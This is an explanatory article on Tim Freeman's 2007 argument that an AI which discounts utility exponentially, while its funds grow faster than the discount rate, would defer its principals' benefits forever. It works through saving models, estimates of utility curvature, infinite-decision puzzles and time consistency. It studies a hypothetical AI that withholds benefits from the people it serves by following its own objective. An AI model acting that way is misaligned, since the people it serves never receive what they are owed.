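# Exponential discounting in AI utility functions and the endless deferral of benefits when growth exceeds the discount rate

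## What is the worry, and who raised it?

Exponential discounting is a rule for comparing benefits that arrive at different dates. Each further year of delay lowers the weight of a benefit by the same proportion. Economists use the rule to model saving and spending, and designers of artificial intelligence (AI) have considered it as a way to handle plans that stretch far ahead. The worry is about an AI that manages resources on other people's behalf. If the resources grow faster than the AI discounts future benefits, it can always do better by its own measure if it saves for one more year. It may therefore defer the benefits endlessly, and the people it is meant to serve may never receive anything.

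Tim Freeman raised the problem on 9 December 2007 on SL4, a mailing list whose members debated how to make advanced AI safe. In *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility* (Freeman, 2007), he imagined an AI that discounts its utility at 10% a year in an economy that grows at 20% a year in dollars, while the dollar cost of utility stays constant. He wrote that such an AI "will defer all gratification until circumstances change".

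Freeman wrote little else about the problem. He described the case in one sentence of an email that is mostly about other things, and he gave no model or proof. The two percentages are an example, not a forecast.

### Utility, discounting and compounding

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that maximises expected utility scores each available action by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products, then picks the action with the highest score. Freeman wanted to write such a function into a machine deliberately. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, sets out an argument that sufficiently capable systems would behave as if they maximised expected utility whatever their designers intended.

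The discount rate, ρ, determines how much less a unit of utility counts for each year it is delayed. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* gives the usual formula, in which a unit of utility t years away has a weight of (1/(1+ρ))^t. At a rate of 10%, next year's utility has a weight of 1/1.1, or about 0.909, and the following year's has a weight of 1/1.1², or about 0.826. *Moral Interlude from The Wizard and the Prophet* likens the discount rate to "the antimatter version of an interest rate", which is a fair comparison because discounting shrinks a weight by the same repeated multiplication that makes a sum grow with interest.

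Resources compound in the same way. A $100 fund that grows at 20% a year becomes $120 after one year and $144 after two, because the second year's growth applies to the first year's gain too.

Freeman's 10% is a discount rate on utility, not money. The distinction matters because people discount future money for many reasons that have nothing to do with caring less about the future. Yudkowsky (2008), an AI safety researcher who wrote *Against discount rates* about six weeks after Freeman's message, separates a discount rate in "pure preferences" from what he calls a pseudo-discount rate, which comes from inflation, returns on other investments or the chance of a catastrophe. Freeman's AI has the pure kind, giving next year's utility less weight simply because it comes next year. The idea of a utility function doesn't determine how high such a rate should be, and *Utility Functions*, a guide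 for theorists of general AI, lists extremely high and extremely low discount rates among the features that might arise in a machine though economists seldom study them.

The table compares the two processes. It assumes that one dollar buys one unit of utility whenever the AI spends it, which is one way to read Freeman's constant dollar cost.

| Years ahead | Weight on utility at a 10% discount rate | $100 after growth at 20% a year | Discounted utility from spending it then |
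|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | $120 | 109 |
| 10 | 0.386 | $619 | 239 |
| 50 | 0.0085 | about $910,000 | about 7,750 |

If the AI spends the $100 today, it scores 100. If it waits fifty years, each unit of utility counts for less than a hundredth of a unit today, but the fund has grown about 9,100-fold, so waiting scores higher. Some writers instead take 10% off the weight each year, which gives 0.9 for the first year rather than 0.909. The AI still gains by waiting, because 1.2 times 0.9 is 1.08.

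After a year, the AI holds $120 and faces the same choice at the same two rates, so it waits again.

### Why the people would object

The AI's principals, the people whose interests it exists to serve, would see a growing balance and no benefits. Suppose one of them is forty when the AI starts work. By the bottom row of the table, this person is ninety, if still alive, and has received no food, medicine or comfort from the fund in fifty years. The AI has made no mistake by the standard of its utility function, which counts only its principals' utility. The discounted value of what it could deliver to them rises by about 9% with every year of delay.

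Freeman was dry about it: "The people who the AI is nominally serving might not like that."

Most people do not mind waiting for a benefit. They put money into pensions and live on less now because they expect to draw the pension while they can still enjoy it. Freeman's AI gives them no date by which the benefit will arrive, and nothing in his example ensures that the people who wait will be the ones who receive it. If the AI counts everyone equally, including people not yet born, a unit of utility for one of them would raise its score just as much as a unit for someone who is now ninety.

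### The design that Freeman was defending

SL4 was a natural place for such an exchange. *SIAI critique*, an attack on one institute's guidelines for safe AI, was also posted to the list and set off a lively discussion. Freeman contributed a paper titled "Using Compassion and Respect to Motivate an Artificial Intelligence" and answered questions about it in late 2007.

Freeman's AI would work out what people want by watching what they do. He described the method to Wei Dai, another participant, in *UCaRtMaAI paper* (2007), a message of 21 November whose heading abbreviates the paper's title. The AI considers many possible explanations of people's behaviour, each made up of guesses about their beliefs, goals and so on. It gives each explanation a prior probability, and simple explanations tend to dominate. Dai asked how the AI would know what a person who says "please get an apple for me"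 really wants, since it could pick the apple or buy it from any of several shops. Freeman answered that this depends on the simplest explanations of that person's past behaviour and everybody else's, because the AI explains everyone's together.

Dai's harder objection was that behaviour does not reveal the scale of anybody's utility. An agent makes the same choices if its whole utility function is multiplied by a positive constant or has a constant added to it. Without a common scale, there is no obvious way to add one person's utility to another's. Freeman replied that in his design utility is a whole number with a fixed maximum, for instance from 0 to 1023. Most rescaled versions of a function would overflow that range and be excluded, and the AI could take a weighted average of the rest. Freeman himself said that the arithmetic is clear once one assumes the bounded range, so the sum depends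 on that assumption. He added that people compare utilities all the time. Nearly everyone would agree that one person's wish to be alive tomorrow outweighs another's wish to have dinner.

The AI then multiplies each person's gain from an action by a compassion coefficient and each person's loss by a respect coefficient. Joshua Fox, also writing on the list, asked why the two had to be separate, since both amount to caring about another agent's utility. Freeman answered that an AI with equal coefficients would behave like Robin Hood, taking money or internal organs from one person whenever someone else needed them slightly more. An AI with far more respect than compassion would do almost nothing, because almost every action, even breathing, harms someone a little. He guessed that respect should be about ten times compassion. At that ratio, an action that gives one person 5 units and takes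 1 unit from another scores 5 minus 10, so the AI would not do it, whereas with equal coefficients it would score 5 minus 1 and the AI would.

Whether the heavy weight on harm guards against endless deferral depends on what the AI counts as harm. It might if going without a benefit for fifty years counts. But if harm means making people worse off than they would be without the AI, then withholding a benefit forever harms nobody, and delay is penalized only through the lighter weight on compassion. Freeman did not discuss this question.

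### Fox's suggestion and Freeman's reply

Fox's other question led to the remark about discounting. The design had trouble with how far ahead the AI should look, how long a period it should consider at once, and where one transaction ends and the next begins. Fox asked whether putting time into the utility function, for example with exponential discounting, could handle all this.

Exponential discounting is appealing because distant outcomes lose weight gradually and never drop to zero. A common alternative is a planning horizon, a last date whose outcomes the agent counts, but a sharp cut-off can make the agent act strangely. Yudkowsky complained of would-be AI designers who could not make their mathematics work for an infinite future and so ended the AI's horizon after a thousand years. He pointed out that such an AI would be willing to take an action that blows up the galaxy in 1,001 years.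 One commenter under *Against discount rates* thought this too harsh, because people living in the year 1000 would not want their galaxy to explode a year later, and an AI that cares about what they want would prevent the explosion. This reply works only if the AI's measure of a good final state includes people's wishes about what comes afterwards, as it does in some designs but not others.

Freeman agreed that discounting removes the odd behaviours that Fox had listed, but he wrote that it adds others, such as the AI saving for ever. He also complained that, without a finite horizon, he did not know how to bound the AI's search through possible plans. He closed by hinting that the AI might guess how to discount at the same time as it guesses people's utilities.

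Critics at the time had other concerns. Two days after Freeman's message, Peter (2007) of the Bayesian Investor Blog wrote in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect* that Freeman's paper came close to what people would need if they had unlimited computing power. He objected that Freeman adjusted parameters to match present intuitions, such as whether the AI pays the grocer, when a sound AI ought to work out the value of property rights itself. He also found no clear explanation of how the AI would infer utility functions from behaviour. He did not mention discounting. Endless deferral does not depend on the details he criticised, and would threaten any AI that discounts at a constant rate and controls a fund under the right conditions.

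### What the case assumes

Freeman stated some of those conditions and left others unspoken. Written out, the case needs five premises.

1. The AI discounts at a constant rate. In the example it is 10%, this year and every year. An AI whose discount rate rose over time might reach a point at which waiting no longer paid.
2. The AI's savings earn a return above the discount rate, and go on earning it. Freeman spoke of the growth of the economy, which is not quite the same thing: an economy can grow at 20% while a particular fund earns more or less than that. The return also has to last. *Rationalists don’t care about the future* argues that exponential discounting eventually outweighs even expansion into space, which is the opposite result, and it follows because growth of that kind slows down in percentage terms while the discount rate stays put.
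3. The price of utility stays constant. A dollar must buy as much utility in fifty years as it buys now. This excludes inflation, since an economy that grew by 20% only because prices rose by 20% would give the AI no reason to wait. It also excludes the ordinary case in which an extra dollar means less to people as they grow richer.
4. There is no end date. An AI that counted nothing after its fiftieth year would save until then and spend the whole fund at the last moment, which is a long wait but a finite one.
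5. There is no risk of loss. The fund cannot be stolen, taxed away or destroyed, and the AI cannot break down before it spends. With the rates in the example, a chance of about 8% a year of losing everything would cancel the gain from waiting.

The assumption that utility has a constant price is hard to reconcile with Freeman's own design, which caps each person's utility at a fixed maximum, such as 1023. Once the fund is large enough to bring everyone to the maximum, the AI has no reason to let it grow further. A literal version of Freeman's AI might therefore stop waiting at some point, though perhaps only after its first principals had died. His phrase "until circumstances change" covers this and every other failure of a premise. How long the AI waits depends on which premise fails first and on how far the return exceeds the discount rate until then.

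## When does waiting beat spending?

At Freeman's rates, a dollar the AI saves for t years adds (1.2/1.1)^t times as much utility as a dollar it spends now, or about 77 times as much after fifty years.

The same comparison works for any pair of rates. Each year of saving multiplies a dollar's discounted value by (1 + r)/(1 + ρ), where r is the return on savings and ρ is the discount rate. If utility is linear, meaning that each dollar buys the same amount of utility however many the AI has already spent, the AI should wait whenever r is higher than ρ and spend the whole fund at once whenever r is lower. Even with a return of 10.1% and a discount rate of 10%, the AI would wait, although fifty years of waiting would raise its score by only about 5%.

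### Growth, returns and the price of utility

Freeman's one-sentence example conflates three quantities that can change independently: how fast the economy grows, how much the AI earns on its savings, and how the price of a unit of utility changes.

Economists relate the real interest rate r to the growth rate g through the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg. Here ρ is the discount rate of ordinary savers, and σ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use the rule to study what interest rates imply about the arrival of advanced AI, and they include an allowance for the chance of dying in ρ. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, they calculate that a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

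With the same settings, an economy growing at 20% would have a return of 21%. If σ were 2, the return would be 41%. If σ were only 0.4, it would be 9%, and an AI with linear utility and a 10% discount rate would spend everything immediately despite the rapid growth. Any of these returns would be unusual, since real rates in the data Chow and colleagues examined never went above 5%.

The price of utility matters in the same way as the price of bread matters to someone with a savings account. Groth (2013), in *Solving the intertemporal consumption/saving problem in discrete and continuous time*, shows how to correct a return for inflation: divide one plus the money return by one plus the inflation rate. For small rates this is close to subtracting one from the other. Putting the price of utility in place of the price of goods gives a corrected rule for the AI. If that price rises at a yearly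 rate π, the AI should wait when

(1 + r)/(1 + π) > 1 + ρ, or roughly r − π > ρ.

At Freeman's rates, the AI waits as long as the price rises by less than 9.1% a year. The rough calculation gives a limit of 10%.

Even with linear utility, waiting can beat spending when the return is below the discount rate, if benefits become cheaper fast enough. For example, if medical progress made a year of healthy life 5% cheaper each year, an AI that discounts at 10% would gain by waiting with a return of only 6%.

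Philanthropists face a similar choice between giving now and investing to give later, and their literature addresses the price problem. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, studies a donor for whom the cost of doing good, the interest rate and the discount rate can all change over time. Figures for that cost are harder to find than theory. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* states that there is no simple model or empirical finding on how the cost of reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) changes over time. Assuming a constant price of utility over fifty years, as Freeman did for his example, is therefore a guess.

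### The saving problem with curved utility

Linear utility describes people poorly, because a hundred dollars matters more to someone who can't pay the rent than to someone with a second home. Economists usually capture this with a function in which consumption c gives utility c^(1 − σ)/(1 − σ), or the logarithm of c when σ is 1. An extra dollar then adds c^(−σ) units of utility. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar stays the same if σ is 0, falls by half if σ is 1, and falls by three quarters if σ is 2.

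How fast someone with this kind of utility should spend a fund is the Ramsey saving problem in its simplest form. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, solves it for a household with a fund of size B, no other income and no end date. He uses continuous compounding, so after t years a dollar grows to e^(rt) dollars and the weight on utility falls to e^(−ρt).

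1. Divide the fund today into pots, one for each future date. A dollar in the pot for date t will be e^(rt) dollars when the household opens it.
2. Each of those dollars adds c(t)^(−σ) units of utility, and each unit has a weight of e^(−ρt). An extra dollar in the pot today therefore adds e^((r − ρ)t) × c(t)^(−σ) to the household's score.
3. In the best plan this figure is the same for every pot. If a dollar added more in the pot for year 30 than in the pot for year 10, the household could do better by moving a dollar from one to the other.
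4. The figure stays the same only if spending grows at the rate (r − ρ)/σ. (This is the Ramsey rule again, with the terms rearranged.)
5. To pay for c(t), the pot for date t must hold c(t) × e^(−rt) today. Since spending grows at the rate in step 4, this equals c(0) × e^(−αt), where α = r − (r − ρ)/σ. Tidying up gives α = (ρ − (1 − σ)r)/σ.
6. All the pots together come to c(0)/α, and they have to use up the fund exactly, so c(0) = αB.

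The household therefore starts by spending at a yearly rate of α times its fund. It faces the same problem at every later date with whatever it has left, so it always spends that share.

Step 6 works only if α is above zero. Otherwise the pots for later dates are at least as big as the pots for earlier ones, there are infinitely many of them, and no fund is large enough to fill them all. An optimal plan exists only if

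ρ > (1 − σ)r.

Whether endless waiting beats spending depends on how the discount rate ρ compares with the growth rate of the utility the money can buy. This comparison is closely related to Freeman's. An untouched fund grows at the rate r, but for σ below 1, the utility from spending it all grows only at (1 − σ)r. If σ is 0.5, for example, a fund that has quadrupled buys only twice as much utility. If σ is 0, the two growth rates are equal, and the condition for deferral is again r > ρ.

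### What goes wrong when there is no best plan

With a return of 20%, a discount rate of 10% and a curvature of 0.5, (1 − σ)r exactly equals ρ. By the formula above, a household with $100 scores about 126 if it spends 10% of its fund a year, 400 if it spends 1%, and 4,000 if it spends 0.01%. If it spends nothing, it scores zero. Trammell makes the general point that when the condition fails, a lower rate of spending always beats a higher one, except that a rate of zero is the worst of all.

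Below the borderline the scores become infinite. Suppose that σ is 0.25 and the household spends 5% of the fund each year. The fund grows at 15%, the utility from each year's spending grows at three quarters of that, or 11.25%, and discounting removes only 10%, so each year adds more to the total than the year before. Spending 6% a year also gives an infinite total, so the household cannot rank the two plans by their totals. When the condition fails, the AI's instructions no longer define a best action, and what it does depends on details of its design. The failure therefore does not quite prove that the AI will hand out nothing.

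The same difficulty arises when returns are uncertain. In *Merton's problem*, an investor also decides how much to put into a risky asset. *The Merton Problem with a Drawdown Constraint on Consumption* (2012) notes that some strategies in this problem reach infinite expected utility if curvature is at or below a threshold. The paper proves that the threshold stays the same when consumption may never drop below a set fraction of its past peak. A promise never to cut benefits too far would not give the AI a best plan, because the strategies that reach infinite expected utility never cut consumption.

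Textbooks often rule out wasteful saving with the *transversality condition*, which requires the present value of whatever remains in the fund to shrink towards zero over time. Present value here is the amount of money today that would grow into the remaining sum at the return r. *High risk aversion Merton's problem without transversality conditions* (2025) describes the condition as excluding leftover value at infinity. An agent with such a leftover could consume a little more now and stay within its budget, so its plan could not have been the best.

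A household with logarithmic utility passes this test at the rates above. It spends 10% of the fund each year, and after fifty years the fund holds about $14,800 for every $100 it started with, which has a present value of 67 cents. An AI that only ever waits fails the test, because the present value of its untouched fund stays at $100 however long it waits. The condition identifies plans that leave money unused, but it does not make an AI spend, and a designer cannot rely on it when r, ρ and σ leave the AI without an optimal plan.

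### Curvature decides the matter

The next table applies the formula to a return of 20% and a discount rate of 10%, both compounded continuously.

| Curvature (σ) | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Yearly spending as a share of the fund | Yearly growth of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% of its earlier value | no optimal plan | none |
| 0.5 | 71% | no optimal plan (borderline) | none |
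| 0.75 | 59% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 5% |

So neither a return above the discount rate nor growth above it is enough to cause endless deferral. An AI with a curvature of 1 would pay out 10% of its fund a year from the first day, even though every dollar it saves earns twice the discount rate. It would still save enough for the fund to grow, and its spending would grow with the fund.

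The borderline lies at σ = 1 − ρ/r, so a higher return widens the range in which the AI defers. With a discount rate of 1%, the borderline is about 0.67 for a return of 3% and about 0.97 for a return of 31%, the two returns Chow and colleagues use. The borderline stays below 1 as long as the discount rate is positive. With logarithmic utility (σ = 1), the household spends the share ρ of its wealth each year whatever the return, because the gain from a higher return and the lower value of extra money to a richer household cancel. When σ is above 1, a higher return makes the household spend a larger share. Trammell points out that an optimal plan then exists even for someone who does not discount. With σ at 2 and a return of 20%, such a person would spend 10% of their wealth a year.

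With annual compounding, the household in Groth's solution for logarithmic utility spends 9.1% of its wealth in the first year instead of 10%, and the borderline for the rates in the table drops from 0.5 to about 0.48.

An AI can also have an optimal plan and still spend much too slowly for its principals. Just above the borderline, at a curvature of 0.55, it would spend 1.8% a year. Trammell gives a formula for what a household loses when it has to spend at a rate suited to a discount rate other than its own. If people with logarithmic utility discount at 10% but their fund pays out at 5%, they are as badly off as if they had lost about 18% of the fund. At a payout of 1%, the equivalent loss is 75%. The loss approaches the whole fund as the payout approaches zero, so endless deferral is the extreme case of a problem that can do considerable damage in milder forms.

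The table assumes that the household lives on the fund alone. With this utility function, the first dollar it consumes is infinitely valuable, so every plan must leave it something to consume each year. The principals of an AI may well have other income. If the fund is small beside what they already consume, and their consumption grows at the rate g, then an extra dollar loses value to them at roughly σg a year, and the AI should wait only if r − σg is above ρ. Suppose that their own consumption grows at 20%, as fast as the fund. With σ at 1, this loss of value cancels the whole return, and the AI should give the money away today, while the principals are still comparatively poor. If their incomes stand still while the fund grows, this reason to spend early disappears.

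### How curved is human utility?

Most estimates of σ for people are well above 0.5. *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK* uses four methods, all of which infer σ from the behavior of people or governments.

- One looks at income tax. It assumes that the government sets rates so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of utility, and works out what curvature would make the actual tax schedule fair in that sense.
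- Another looks at how consumption growth responds to interest rates. By step 4 of the derivation, a household with high curvature will barely change its spending plans when the return rises.
- A third compares how demand for a type of good, such as food, responds to income and to price. It assumes that the benefit people get from the good does not depend on what else they buy.
- The last uses insurance. People whose utility is more curved will pay more to avoid a loss.

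The four methods give compatible answers, with a central estimate of 1.5. The confidence interval excludes 1, the value the UK government used in its official guidance. At 1.5, an AI with the rates in the table would spend about 13% of its fund each year.

Other evidence points to a wider range. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. They concluded that published estimates are too high on average because of publication bias, the tendency of some results to get published more easily than others. After correcting for it, they put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The studies in the collection deliberately separate risk aversion from people's willingness to shift consumption from one year to another, whereas the standard model uses one number for both. If the two differ in real people, an AI deciding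 whether to wait needs to know the willingness to shift consumption, and an estimate of risk aversion may be a poor substitute.

Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, makes the more basic objection that neither gambles nor savings reveal how much better off a person is with more money unless one adds strong assumptions. Suppose someone's choices between gambles fit logarithmic utility. They pick the gamble they value at the largest certain sum, and they would make the same choices whether their wellbeing rose with the logarithm of income or rose in direct proportion to income and they simply disliked risk. Wellbeing has a curvature of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, which are on opposite sides of the borderline. Hammitt argues that saving is ambiguous in the same way, since people may prefer smooth consumption for its own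 sake. He also notes that tax schedules may reflect a special concern for the badly off as well as the value of money to them.

Matthew Adler and John Broome have an answer to the point about gambles. According to Hammitt, they treat people as neutral towards risk in wellbeing itself, so any caution people show about money must come from how money affects their wellbeing. On that assumption, the gambles do reveal curvature. But the assumption is a substantive claim about wellbeing, and a designer who used estimates of 1.5 in an AI would be relying on it or something like it.

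The estimates also come from ordinary incomes. Equitable Growth (2025), a think tank in Washington, proposed giving more weight to poorer households when the government adds up the costs and benefits of a policy. A dollar to a household on about $14,000 a year gets 25 times the weight of a dollar to one on about $140,000, which corresponds to a curvature of roughly 1.4. The proposal stops adjusting the weights outside that range, which covers about 85% of US households, because researchers know little about the value of money beyond it. A fund that grows 9,100-fold in fifty years could raise its principals' incomes far above this range, to levels where nobody has measured the curvature. Both endless deferral and the condition for an optimal plan depend on the curvature at those levels.

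A further complication is that what money can buy will change over time. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, observes that data on risk-taking show the curvature of utility at one date, and that data on saving show how the value of an extra dollar changes between dates. Neither is enough to work out how fast utility grows, because people can make the same financial choices today in two scenarios where their future utility is very different.

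### Many beneficiaries

Even if every person's utility has a curvature of 2, the utility of an AI that serves them all can still be close to linear because the AI, unlike a household, can help more people instead of giving more to the same ones.

Freeman's AI multiplies each principal's gain by a coefficient and adds up the results, and ordinary utilitarian measures of welfare are also sums over individuals. Suppose the AI looks after people who each live on $10,000 a year. Giving one of them $1 million produces only about 11 times as much utility as giving that person $1,000, because each additional dollar helps less than the one before. But giving $1,000 each to a thousand such people produces a thousand times as much. As long as there are more people in the same position, the AI's total rises in proportion to its spending, whatever the curvature of each person's utility. The simple rule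 then applies again, and the AI waits if its return is above its discount rate.

A ceiling on each person's utility would not change this while there are still people left to help. At the rates in the table, the same result holds even if the AI's utility is not perfectly linear in total spending, as long as its curvature is 0.5 or less.

The number of people limits the advantage of waiting. Once the AI's fund is large enough to make a real difference to everyone, more money can only go to people who have already received some, and diminishing returns in each person's utility start to matter. But the fund may take a long time to get that large. If nothing destroys it and its growth does not slow, $1 million growing at 20% a year takes about 87 years to reach $8 trillion, enough to give $1,000 to each of 8 billion people. Most people alive when the AI began would be dead by then. If the AI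 also counts future people, and can create more of them at a constant cost with each life adding to its score, the limit disappears.

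## Why does the agent never settle on a date, and is it inconsistent?

When an AI's utility is close to linear and its return stays above its discount rate, it has no best date to spend. At Freeman's rates, waiting one more year always raises the score by about 9%. Never spending the $100 fund scores zero, which is worse than spending it at any time, including today.

Splitting the money between several dates does not help. If the AI makes a finite number of payments, it can raise the total by 9% by delaying each one by a year. If it pays out a fixed share of the fund every year forever, it has no optimal plan, like the household, because a lower share eventually gives a larger running total than a higher one, unless the lower share is zero.

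### A search that never finishes

The lack of an optimum also explains why Freeman could not see how to bound the AI's search without a finite horizon. Suppose a planning program looks n years ahead and works backwards from the last year.

1. In the last year, the program can only spend, so a dollar is worth 1.
2. One year earlier, spending is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. The program chooses to wait.
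3. The same comparison comes out the same way in every earlier year, so a dollar today is worth (1.2/1.1)^n.

The program computes a value of 2.4 with ten years of lookahead and about 6,000 with a hundred. Its first action is always to wait, and it always plans to spend on the last date it considers. More computing power extends the lookahead, which only moves that date further away.

Exponential discounting normally prevents this. If the AI could earn at most one unit of utility a year, then at a 10% discount rate everything from year 74 onwards would add less than 0.01 to its score. The program could stop there and know how large its error might be. Payoffs that grow at 20% a year remove that guarantee. The cap on each person's utility in Freeman's design might restore it if the cap applies to each year separately and the number of people is fixed. He did not discuss this, suggesting instead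 that a "horizon-free scheme" in another paper might be part of a solution.

### The wine, the trust and the foundation

Philosophers had been discussing problems like this for more than twenty years by then. John Pollock published one in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes. The problem is when the owner of a bottle of EverBetter Wine should drink it, given that the wine keeps improving forever.

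*When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (Landesman, 1995) presents the version closest to Freeman's, in a two-page article about altruists who face an endless series of better options and no best one. In Clark's description of the case in *Paradoxes from A to Z* (2012), a trust's money will go to an organisation that fights famine and poverty when the trust closes. The money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do, and the world lasts for ever. Closing the trust later therefore always helps more people, but if it never closes, it helps nobody.

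Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) gives a numerical example of a similar puzzle. A foundation has $100 million to spend on an incurable disease, and $100 relieves one patient's symptoms for a year. That price stays constant in real terms, like the dollar cost of utility in Freeman's example. The foundation could treat a million patients for a year now or, if its investments earned 5% above inflation, ten million after about 47 years.

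The donor in *The philanthropist's paradox* does not discount future happiness. The donor tells the executors of a trust to keep investing until the money will do as much good as possible, so they never pay out. Any real return above zero is enough to make such a donor wait, whereas Freeman's AI waits only if the return is above 10%.

### Would a good enough date do?

The agent could stop looking for the best date and accept a good one. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, reports a disagreement about whether this is rational. Roy Sorensen holds that when there is no best option, any choice is irrational. Pollock and several others think it obvious that one may pick some arbitrarily high option. If a genie offered someone any level of wellbeing they liked, they could reasonably name a very high one.

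How well this works depends on whether utility has an upper limit. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, consider a person whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life levels off, the person can pick a large number and get nearly all the value available. If it rises in proportion to length, no number comes close, and the person can say only that a longer life is better than a shorter one. Freeman's AI is in the second position, because putting off any date by ten years more than doubles the score.

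Clark thinks the trust has a natural stopping point. Its purpose is to fight famine and poverty, and because it grows faster than they do, it will one day be large enough to end them. He concedes that the trustees could do more good by waiting longer, and that some earlier date would probably have been good enough too. His answer is persuasive for a trust with a limited purpose, but Freeman's AI has no such purpose. It adds up utility, and its utility function doesn't define any total as enough.

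A designer could add a threshold for a good enough score, but choosing the threshold amounts to choosing a date. The first acceptable date is year 27 if the threshold is 1,000 and year 53 if it is 10,000.

The AI also needs an instruction to take the first acceptable date, because every later date passes the test as well. Without that instruction, it could wait forever while always choosing an acceptable plan. It must also keep discounting its scores to the same starting year. Suppose that it instead recalculates its score each year, giving full weight to utility in the current year. At the start it plans to spend in year 27. By year 13 the fund holds $1,070, so spending it immediately scores above the threshold of 1,000, and the AI pays out fourteen years earlier than planned.

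Tucker separates two motives for accepting less than the most one could get. A satisficer in his strict sense wants a certain amount for its own sake and does not want as much as possible. Other people want as much as possible but settle for less because of an obstacle, such as the lack of a best option. He argues that the usual defences of satisficing support only the second motive. That motive is less reliable for an AI that can revise its plans, because the AI still has a reason to postpone the date whenever it reconsiders.

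### Would it help to bind the AI?

The second answer is to make the chosen date irrevocable. Arntzenius and colleagues develop this answer through several puzzles about infinite series of choices. In one, a man in Purgatory accepts a day in Hell in return for two days in Heaven afterwards. The next evening God offers him the same deal again, adding the two new days in Heaven to those he is already owed. He accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. The days he is owed accumulate as the balance of the AI's fund does.

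In *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, Barrett and Arntzenius describe a related case in which an agent who makes the largest possible profit on every transaction ends up worse off than one who makes the smallest. In a version by Arntzenius and colleagues, a bank repeatedly gives a man ten numbered rouble notes, and each time he must burn the lowest-numbered note he holds. His pile grows by nine notes a round, but the rounds speed up so that infinitely many fit into an hour, and by the end of the hour he has burned every note.

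According to Arntzenius and colleagues, the man in Purgatory goes wrong because he judges each offer without asking what he will do about later ones. Suppose Freeman's AI did ask. If it expects to wait for ever, waiting is worth nothing and it should spend the $100 today. But next year it would reason in the same way and spend then. If it expects to spend next year, waiting is worth 109, so it should wait. No forecast it makes of its own behaviour turns out to be correct. If it will choose well next year, it can get at least the 109 from spending then, so it waits today. The same is true every year, so it always waits and gets nothing. Freeman's prediction of endless deferral therefore fits a planner that assumes it will carry out its latest plan, but not one that forecasts its own choices correctly.

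Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which this kind of foresight does not help the agent. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She wants as much apple as possible, but she wants even more to stay in the Garden, and she will lose her place there if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the one in front of her. They conclude that if her current choice has no influence on her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece.

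Eve can avoid disaster if she can commit irrevocably, for example to taking the first million pieces and no more, although there is still no best number to choose. A plan she can revise doesn't help, because after a million pieces she will want one more. Similarly, an AI that plans to spend in year 50 but can reconsider will find, when year 50 comes, that spending in year 51 scores 9% more. Arntzenius and colleagues say that rational people who cannot commit themselves may suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

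Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, disputes this defence of standard decision theory. He suggests rejecting the claim that a disaster does not count against a decision rule if it happens only to agents who cannot bind themselves. A designer can leave the dispute open, because the principals get nothing whether the fault lies in the AI's decision rule or in its inability to commit, and the designer can change either.

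The AI can bind itself more easily than Eve can. Jamie Dreier pointed out that Eve's commitment would have to be extremely robust, because if she had even a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many. The AI has to spend only once, and it cannot take the money back afterwards. Random mistakes could even help the principals. If the AI had a 1% chance each year of paying out the fund by mistake, it would have about a 63% chance of doing so within a century.

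Agreeing on the date is harder. If the AI knows that it will wait forever without a commitment, it should accept any date, even today. But if it assumes that it will carry out its own plans, it will prefer the year after any date its designer proposes, so somebody else has to choose.

### Has the AI changed its mind?

A person who keeps putting something off has usually gone back on a plan. They meant to start on Monday, but when Monday comes they would rather start on Tuesday. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked which ways of discounting lead to such reversals. Among rules that weight a benefit only by how far in the future it is, exponential discounting is the only one that never causes a reversal, according to the summary of his result in *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011).

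We can check this with Freeman's AI. At the start, it scores spending in year 11 about 9% above spending in year 10. When year 10 arrives, the fund holds $619. Spending it then would score 619, and waiting one more year would score about 675, again 9% more. The AI's ranking of the two years hasn't changed, and it never intended to spend in year 10, so waiting is consistent with its earlier preferences.

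Lattimore and Hutter define an agent as consistent if the best plans it makes at different dates agree. Freeman's AI has no best plan to compare. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that a best plan exists assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, but the payoffs in Freeman's example grow without limit. Still, the AI never changes its ranking of any two dates, so it is not time-inconsistent in the ordinary sense of having a preference that reverses as time passes.

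*Hyperbolic discounting* does produce reversals. It gives a benefit D days away a weight of 1/(1 + κD), where κ sets how strongly the person discounts. The weight falls steeply over the first few days and then more and more slowly. With κ = 0.2, this rule reproduces a pattern that Lattimore and Hutter mention, in which many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day.

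| When the person chooses | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110, one day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the $100 is due | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| On the day the $100 is due | 100 | 91.7 |

With a constant rate, the extra day would lower the weight by the same proportion in both rows, so whichever sum was worth more in the first would also be worth more in the second.

Hyperbolic weights would not make the fund pay out reliably either. They eventually fall more slowly than the fund grows at 20% a year, so a hyperbolic agent would also prefer spending at some distant date to spending today.

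### An AI that always plans to spend in ten years

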